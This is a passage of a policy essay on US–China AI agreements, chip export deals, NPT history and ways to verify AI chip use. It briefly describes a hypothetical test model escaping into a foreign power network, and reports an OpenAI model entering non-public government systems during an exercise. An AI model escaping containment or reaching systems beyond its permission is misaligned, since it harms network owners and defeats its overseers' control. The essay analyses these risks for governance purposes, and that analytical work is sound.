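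Bessent described the military understanding in a television interview the next day, according to a Reuters report that AsiaOne published as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and later that no "major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". If a general ordered an offensive in which AI-guided drones chose their own targets, the attack would satisfy the second version but break the first.

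Neither side has explained how the Shenzhen understanding will work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. It covers much more than the 2024 Lima statement, which was limited to nuclear weapons. Both governments reported the Lima statement, but the public knows of the Shenzhen understanding mainly through one American official.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account | How firm |
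|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | White House text, September | Government text, September | Written, in nearly matching words |
| Channel for incidents | White House text, September | Government text, September | Written, without procedures |
| Testing models before release | Bessent's speech, 10 November | Missing from the public summary | An American agenda item |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Press reports, 19 November | Missing from Xinhua's account | No published content |
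| Humans in major military decisions | Bessent's interview, 20 November | Only a general call for human control of AI | Described afterwards by one side |

It is also unclear whether the dialogue has met. Two days before the summit, the governments had not announced a separate date for it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The governments may count the presidents' conversation as the November exchange, since Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session by early December. The presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

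### Warning each other of incidents

The incident channel is the most practical part of the September agreement. Suppose a model under test at an American company breaks out and enters the network of a Chinese power company. A warning would prevent a crisis only if several things went right:

1. The company notices the escape and tells the US government.
2. American officials decide that the incident is serious enough to report.
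3. Somebody in Beijing receives the message and understands it.
4. Chinese leaders believe that it was an accident and hold back from retaliating.

The example is plausible. In June 2026, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics site. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

Public statements do not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents should be reported or what happens after an alert, EconoTimes reported. Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, a government could mistake a technical accident for an attack. In both countries, the people who know how to test models often lack political authority, and those with authority often lack the technical skill, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for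 the Bureaucratic Complexities*. A diplomat who receives an alert might therefore not know what to ask.

Commentators have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline, but the hotline agreement was much more detailed. The American–Soviet memorandum of June 1963 specified teleprinters, a cable route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and a backup radio link. In 1971 the two governments added a duty to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to war. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, IAEA members adopted a convention that requires governments to report nuclear accidents whose radiation could affect other countries. The two superpowers had accepted a similar duty to each other fifteen years earlier, but the disaster prompted the wider agreement.

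Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* uses the two navies' consultations on safety at sea, which began in 1998, as a model. It finds that such talks last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit. Even so, China suspended the naval talks in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and resumed them only in 2024. If an AI channel closed during a dispute over Taiwan, the two governments couldn't use it when misreading a cyberattack would be most dangerous.

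### Fifteen per cent, then twenty-five

American companies have been unable to sell their best AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia designed a slower chip, the H20, to stay within the limits. The Trump administration restricted the H20 in April 2025, then reversed that decision in July. In August Trump agreed to let Nvidia and AMD export certain chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue, according to Chatham House's *Trump's AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025).

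Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter when the April restriction began, and 15% of that would be about $690 million. The payment does not change what the chip can do. Chatham House argued that if H20 exports are too dangerous the government should block them all, and that a levy undermines the case for having controls. Accepting a risk in exchange for money makes it hard to convince other countries that the controls exist for security, even though a government may reasonably accept a small risk for a large gain. The payment also raised a legal problem, because the US constitution forbids taxes on exports and a 2018 law bars the government from charging for export licences.

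Four months later the concession grew. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%. The H200 scores about 16,000 on the performance measure in American export rules, against about 2,400 for the H20. A Commerce Department rule in January 2026 set the terms:

- Officials review each licence application individually.
- An independent laboratory in the United States tests the chips before they go to China.
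- Chinese customers may receive no more than half the volume of a chip that American customers buy.
- Buyers must have procedures to keep out unauthorised users, including remote ones.

The testing rule also helps with the constitutional problem. The chips are made in Taiwan and have to enter the United States for testing, so the government can collect its 25% as an import tariff.

These conditions are real and, unlike the November 2025 requirements for the Gulf states, public. But the cap on volume still allows large sales. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100 and has more memory. If American customers bought 200,000 H200s, Chinese customers could buy 100,000, enough to train a frontier model, as in the earlier Emirati example.

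Supporters of the sales argue that Chinese developers who depend on Nvidia will do less to help Huawei, its main Chinese competitor, improve. The trade has been too small to test this. Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 soon after the 2025 deal, and in November 2026 Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" for the H200 while Chinese companies built their own chips. American reactor makers also sold less in India than they had hoped.

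### The rule that came before the summit

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met, the Commerce Department tightened chip controls again. The new restrictions included the rule on Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad, which took effect on the day of the meeting. Chinese companies can still apply to buy H200s for use in China. Bessent said the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy and credited Trump with "a very firm line".

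Washington's decision to restrict chips in November is some evidence that it is not trading them for cooperation on AI safety, because that was an odd time to restrict access if Trump wanted to exchange it for Chinese concessions on AI. The presidents still discussed AI, and Bessent said that the understanding on military decisions would survive the competition between the two countries. But Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the chip dispute remained open, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new curbs to test the improvement in relations.

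The policy is also hard to predict. The same administration restricted the H20, released it for a fee, released a chip more than six times as powerful for a larger fee, and then closed the rental route. Bessent has had to play down his differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions. Both China and US allies could reasonably doubt that an American promise about chips would last.

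### Whether the sales have weakened allied controls

A 2025 Chatham House article made the main argument about allies. Washington had persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to give up sales to China on national security grounds, and it might struggle to make such requests again if it sold exceptions to its own companies. The article also reported that policymakers feared American pressure to move allied technology to the United States. In April 2026 Chatham House added that US policy changes disrupt industrial planning in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan.

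This is a prediction, and what the allies have done since gives it little support so far.

The Netherlands extended its controls to more equipment for measuring and inspecting chips in April 2025, before the 15% deal, so the extension is not evidence of the deal's effect. The Dutch are not known to have withdrawn any of their licence requirements since. In September 2025, a month after the deal, the Dutch government even used an emergency law to take control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, European carmakers feared parts shortages, and the government suspended its order in November. Chinese retaliation appears to have influenced Dutch policy more in those months than American chip sales did.

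Japan added more chip technologies to its export controls in May 2025. In October it began applying wider checks, which it had adopted in April, to goods that could end up in conventional weapons. Japan also has its own dispute with China over Taiwan, during which China restricted exports of dual-use goods to Japan in January 2026. Japan might therefore keep its controls whatever chips the United States sold to China.

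South Korea is a poor test because it relied much less on its own controls. American rules stop Samsung and SK Hynix from selling their most advanced memory chips directly to China, and their factories in China depend on American permission for equipment. Yet Nvidia may sell the same kind of memory to Chinese buyers as part of its H200 once the US government has collected its share. Korean officials could fairly complain about this if Washington asked them to do more.

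The strongest evidence for the Chatham House argument would be an ally refusing an American request and citing the Nvidia sales as the reason. None of the three governments is publicly known to have done this, though such refusals usually stay private. Their companies were complaining about the American restrictions before the deal. In September 2024, the head of the Dutch toolmaker ASML said the restrictions seemed increasingly motivated by economics. The sales have probably made that complaint more persuasive, but they have not yet visibly loosened the allies' controls.

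### How two rivals drafted the NPT

In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union together wrote a worldwide limit on the spread of nuclear weapons. The UN General Assembly had called for a treaty in 1961, on an Irish proposal, and the two governments submitted competing drafts in 1965. They disagreed mainly over an American plan for a NATO fleet that would carry nuclear missiles and have crews from several countries. Moscow saw the fleet as a way for West Germany to gain a share in nuclear weapons.

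President Lyndon Johnson's administration let the fleet plan lapse. By the end of 1966, American and Soviet negotiators had privately agreed on the treaty's central wording, which barred nuclear states from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone. The United States kept its existing weapons on allied territory in Europe under American custody. It explained to the Soviets how it interpreted the treaty on this point, and they did not object. A special arrangement for allies had blocked the general rule, which became possible when Washington gave up the part that worried Moscow most.

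On 24 August 1967 the two delegations submitted separate but identical drafts to a disarmament committee in Geneva. They left the article on inspections blank, because West Germany, Italy and their partners wanted to keep their own European inspectorate, Euratom. Over the next ten months other governments won several changes:

- Non-aligned countries, with Mexico prominent among them, obtained the duty to negotiate towards disarmament in Article VI. The 1967 drafts had mentioned disarmament only in the preamble.
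- Mexico also strengthened the promise of help with peaceful nuclear energy and secured recognition of regional nuclear-free zones.
- Euratom's members won the right to negotiate safeguards with the IAEA as a group.
- Italy and others got an initial term of 25 years in place of an unlimited one.
- Sweden helped to secure the option of a review every five years.

The General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. India abstained, objecting that the treaty did not limit existing arsenals.

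### What made it possible, and what is missing

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a draft of the Nonproliferation Treaty in 1967, while the United States was fighting in Vietnam against a government that Moscow armed and its allies were restricting technology sales to the Soviet bloc through CoCom. The United States had roughly 31,000 nuclear warheads that year, and the Soviet Union had about 8,000. Neither Bessent's claim of an American lead nor the chip controls would therefore rule out a common draft on AI.

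The superpowers agreed to the NPT because both feared the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries, and because the treaty let them keep their own. They did not limit their own missiles until 1972. A cap on frontier AI would be harder to agree on, as the missile limits were, because it would bind the United States and China before anyone else. A limit like the NPT would instead stop dangerous abilities from spreading to others, for example by barring the release of model weights that could help somebody make a biological weapon. In September Xi spoke of guarding together against the "misuse or malicious use" of AI, which suggests some common ground. China would give up more under such a limit, because its companies depend more on open weights. The United States would have to show that it was not just protecting its own companies' closed models.

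The drafters of the Non-Proliferation Treaty also had a committee in Geneva that met for months each year, with the United States and the Soviet Union as joint chairs and eight non-aligned countries as members. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI meets for up to two days a year, and the United States and China lead separate groups, Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization. In 1967 the IAEA was already ten years old and ready to take on inspections. Washington and Moscow also both accepted the idea of a worldwide rule, while Trump told the leaders at Shenzhen that he opposed one for AI.

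The American–Chinese talks resemble the early NPT negotiations in some ways. The two presidents are in frequent contact and have promised in writing to warn each other about accidents, much as Washington and Moscow had the hotline before the NPT. The first drafts of that treaty came four years after the UN called for one, and a common draft took two more. By that measure, the American–Chinese talks are still at an early stage two and a half years after Geneva. But each side had proposed a complete treaty text by 1965, whereas Washington and Beijing have yet to publish a draft of any limit on AI.

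If the United States and China do write an agreement, other countries may be less able to improve it than they were with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. West Germany, Japan and Sweden had bargaining power then because each could have built a bomb, so the treaty was worth little without their signatures. Few countries could soon train a frontier model of their own, so the United States and China need fewer signatures. The suppliers of chips and chipmaking tools, above all Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, would still have bargaining power, because neither country could be sure where the chips were going without their cooperation.

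## How AI chips and models differ from nuclear material

Nuclear history can guide AI deals only where the two technologies, or the governments handling them, behave alike. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that a nuclear weapon is a narrow military device, while AI has uses across the economy. AI is also mostly software, private companies build it, and governments disagree about how dangerous it is.

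Kotasthane (2026), in *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?*, makes the critics' case against the nuclear comparison from the point of view of a buyer, India. The comparison suggests that whoever gets a capability first should deny it to everyone else. Kotasthane thinks this fails because rivals soon catch up, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek did despite American chip controls, and advises India to treat AI as a general-purpose technology. By contrast, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has likened selling AI chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

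Some defenders of the nuclear comparison want to copy the nuclear institutions. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the NPT and the IAEA "one of the clearest historical analogues" for governing advanced AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites the IAEA's success in building agreement on safeguards to answer the charge that the agency failed. Hatz offers a more modest defence that is harder to fault, arguing that it is also useful to learn that a nuclear method would not work for AI. Most of the critics' points concern the technology, whereas the history of the India exemption is largely about how governments respond to one another's exceptions. That history could apply to AI even if chips and uranium have little in common.

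### A handful of suppliers

The Nuclear Suppliers Group has 48 members, several of which can sell a complete reactor. Advanced AI chips depend on far fewer suppliers. ASML dominates the market for the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and only three companies make high-bandwidth memory.

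Fewer suppliers could copy an American exception for chips than could copy the India exemption. Huawei made an estimated 805,000 AI chips in 2025, too few to meet Chinese demand, and was not exporting any, according to AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025). In a 2024 count, 100 of 103 Chinese models had been trained on American hardware. The argument that a rival will supply whatever Washington refuses was therefore much weaker for chips than for reactors, though it will become stronger if Chinese production grows.

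Because few countries supply AI chips, one government can also loosen controls without the consent of others. The United States had to persuade more than forty governments before it could sell reactors to India, but it exempted the UAE's approved chip buyers by itself. Having few suppliers therefore makes a lenient deal easier to make, though less likely to spread. On balance it favours common controls, because a few governments could agree to track every new chip from the factory, and no group of reactor sellers was ever that small.

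### Chips that fall behind

A reactor runs for decades, and its owner can often buy fuel from another country. A chip loses its value much sooner. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the amount of new AI computing capacity doubles every nine months. If the world's total stock grows at the same pace, and a partner buys once and then stops, its share will halve every nine months, falling to about a sixteenth of its original size after three years.

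The partner therefore has to keep ordering chips, and the exporter can add conditions each time. If governments agreed on a common security standard in 2028, the United States could make it a condition of the next order. This makes chip deals less dangerous than reactor deals, whose terms may last thirty years.

However, this leverage applies only to new capability, because chips go out of date long before they wear out. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia processors at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, roughly 98% would still work after five years.

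### The same ability for less compute

Those old chips can also do more over time, because developers find better training methods that reduce the compute needed for a given AI capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability, compared the scores with training compute and release dates, and estimated that the compute needed falls about sixfold a year. Better software does not reduce the 25 kilograms that the IAEA uses as its yardstick for a uranium bomb.

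If a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, dividing by six each year gives the second column below. The third column is based on a 90-day training run on Nvidia H100s working at 40% of full speed, as in the earlier Emirati example. The last column applies the abandoned Diffusion Rule's cap of 50,000 H100s for a country without an agreement.

| | Operations needed | H100s for a 90-day run | Runs possible at once under the cap |
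|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 1 |
| In one year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5,300 | 9 |
| In two years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 890 | 56 |

A deal built on chip numbers weakens in this way even if both governments follow it exactly. To keep the deal as strict as it was at the start, the exporter would have to cut the cap to a sixth of its level every year, which would mean taking back chips the partner had paid for. The November 2026 rule on remote access has the same weakness. Its limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s, and in two years that many chips could finish this task in about 107 days.

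The sixfold rate is uncertain. Ho and colleagues calibrated it on three families of models and got results from no improvement to a fiftyfold gain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of twofold to sixfold. At twofold, the task would still need about 8,000 H100s in two years, and the cap would allow six runs at once. The estimate also assumes compute needs fall at the same rate for small and large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many improvements help little in small runs and a lot in large ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an accounting of progress from 2012 to 2023 in which such improvements supplied a 2,700-fold gain out of 6,930-fold. The table may therefore exaggerate how soon small clusters will become dangerous.

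The problem already seems to affect some rules. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December 2026 by Anthropic's chief science officer, gives data on the company's training. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan attributed this to rapid algorithmic progress. The Diffusion Rule's controls on closed model weights began at 10²⁶ operations, so they would have missed most of these models.

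In *backslashN's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter backslashN (2026) saw bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute, since unmonitored clusters might soon be large enough to matter. That conclusion is fair for abilities that already exist but less convincing for the frontier, because Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Chip limits can slow a partner's progress towards new abilities, but they do much less to stop existing ones from spreading. A bilateral deal is safer if its terms expire, because the exporter can then adjust them. The July 2026 exemption for eight American companies in the UAE has no end date.

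### Compute that crosses borders without a shipment

A foreign customer of an enrichment plant has to take delivery of the uranium, which inspectors can weigh, whereas a data centre's customer can send data and receive a trained model over the internet. AI Frontiers reported in 2025 that the Chinese companies ByteDance and Alibaba were using large numbers of American chips in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia.

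A chip deal with one country can supply computing power to customers in another without a second sale, because they can use the chips remotely. This makes bilateral chip deals more dangerous than their nuclear equivalents when a local company runs the data centre and chooses its customers.

Renting can also strengthen control if the exporter owns the chips. AI Frontiers recommends that American companies rent out chips in data centres in the United States instead of selling them abroad. They could then check each customer, look for very large training runs and close accounts that broke the rules, which they can't do once they have sold the chips. The drawback is that customers have to trust the exporter's government, and Washington's sudden order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 gave foreign buyers a reason not to.

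### Weights that can be copied

A government that gives away a kilogram of plutonium has one kilogram less, and the recipient cannot copy it. Model weights are files, so a thief can copy them without removing the originals and pass them to any number of people.

The nearest nuclear parallel to model weights is a centrifuge design. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. But those buyers still needed thousands of precisely made machines and a supply of uranium. Someone with stolen weights needs only enough chips to run the model, usually far fewer than were needed to train it.

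Suppose the United States shared the weights of a powerful model with ten governments, and each had a 2% chance of losing them to thieves in a given year. The chance that at least one would lose them that year is about 18%. Once one did, careful security in the other nine countries would no longer keep the model secret. Sharing weights is therefore the most dangerous kind of AI deal for international controls, since every new partner adds a risk that all the others bear. A partner that uses the model through the developer's servers doesn't create this risk. Publishing the weights openly ends the secrecy altogether, regardless of any deal's terms.

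### No agreed line between peaceful and dangerous use

The line between civilian and military use is blurred in nuclear law, because the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel and bomb material, but governments can at least measure how enriched the uranium is. Nobody has such a measure for AI. A model that finds a flaw in a hospital's software can help the staff fix it or, if an extortionist runs the model first, help the extortionist exploit it.

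Compute thresholds are a rough substitute. Avellar and Grunewald warn that some of the worst uses, such as work on weapons of mass destruction, may need only modest amounts of compute. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers set common limits using pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan welcomed the idea but sees serious drawbacks, because later training can add a lot of ability without changing the loss. Radar Digital cites three versions of Claude Sonnet that had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Anthropic would instead combine tests of finished models with measures of how well they evade monitoring and what share of the work of building new AI they do.

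Until governments agree on a workable definition of AI misuse, a partner's promise not to misuse AI is hard to test, unlike the UAE's promise not to enrich uranium. The lack of a definition makes AI deals more dangerous, because two governments can sign a reassuring text that rules out very little. The first deal to include a workable definition could therefore influence many later ones.

### Checks that could stand in for inspectors

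Bilateral nuclear deals can rely on the IAEA for checks, but each AI exporter has to arrange its own. Researchers have worked on several checks that a shared inspectorate might later use.

| Check | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Chip location | A chip that answers from too far away or stops answering | Chips in transit or storage, and who is using a chip |
| Workload records | Undeclared work in a known data centre | Work in secret data centres |
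| Data-centre visits | Missing chips and dummy servers | Changes between visits, and most remote misuse |
| Satellite images | Large undeclared data centres | Small or well-hidden ones |

Checking a chip's location is the method closest to use. Engineers have built a basic version for the H100, and Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a full system would cost under $1 million for the chips' software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers that check their location. But if the system assumes ordinary internet delays, a chip on a faster private fibre link may seem closer than it is. An adversary who took over one of the servers could also fake the results.

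A cruder proposal would require owners to send randomly chosen chips to an American embassy within a day or two. If an owner had secretly sold a tenth of its chips, a request for 30 would include at least one missing chip about 96% of the time. The method needs a register of who owns each chip, which the United States has not yet created.

Workload records are meant to show what the chips are doing. In the scheme in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), an inspector's equipment records a time and a short code (a hash) for all data entering or leaving a data centre. The owner must later show that its declared work matches those codes. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log the purpose and computing time of every job. They think a basic log would be too easy to cheat, but that extra measures could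 limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of the computing, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could hide the work of 6,000, enough to complete the task in the earlier table within a year. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that users might disguise forbidden work as permitted work, and that monitoring known chips cannot rule out training elsewhere.

Inspectors could visit data centres now, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), but visits require many staff and cannot be continuous. Audits strong enough to catch a determined cheat are not yet feasible. In the Super Micro smuggling case, prosecutors allege that one defendant posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection. Video inspections are cheaper, but a cheat could show the inspector AI-generated pictures.

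Finding secret sites is the hardest part, as it was for the IAEA in Iraq. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can usually spot a data centre with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, because it draws about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. The cooling at a site with 1,000 looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 would fit in a 12-metre container. At the sixfold rate, the number of chips needed for a 90-day run of the task in the table would fall below the equivalent of 10,000 H100s in about eight months. This detection limit comes from a single open analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. But concealment would make the search harder, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that perhaps a million of the 20.2 million AI chips made so far have no known owner.

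Bilateral AI deals are more dangerous than nuclear ones for now because AI has no inspectorate, so each exporter chooses its own checks and can keep the results secret. The same deals could help fill this gap. Avellar and Grunewald argue that export controls are a good place to test methods that a future treaty would need, and a partner that wants chips has a reason to accept those methods. Independent auditors could do much of the checking, but the United States has no system for accrediting them.
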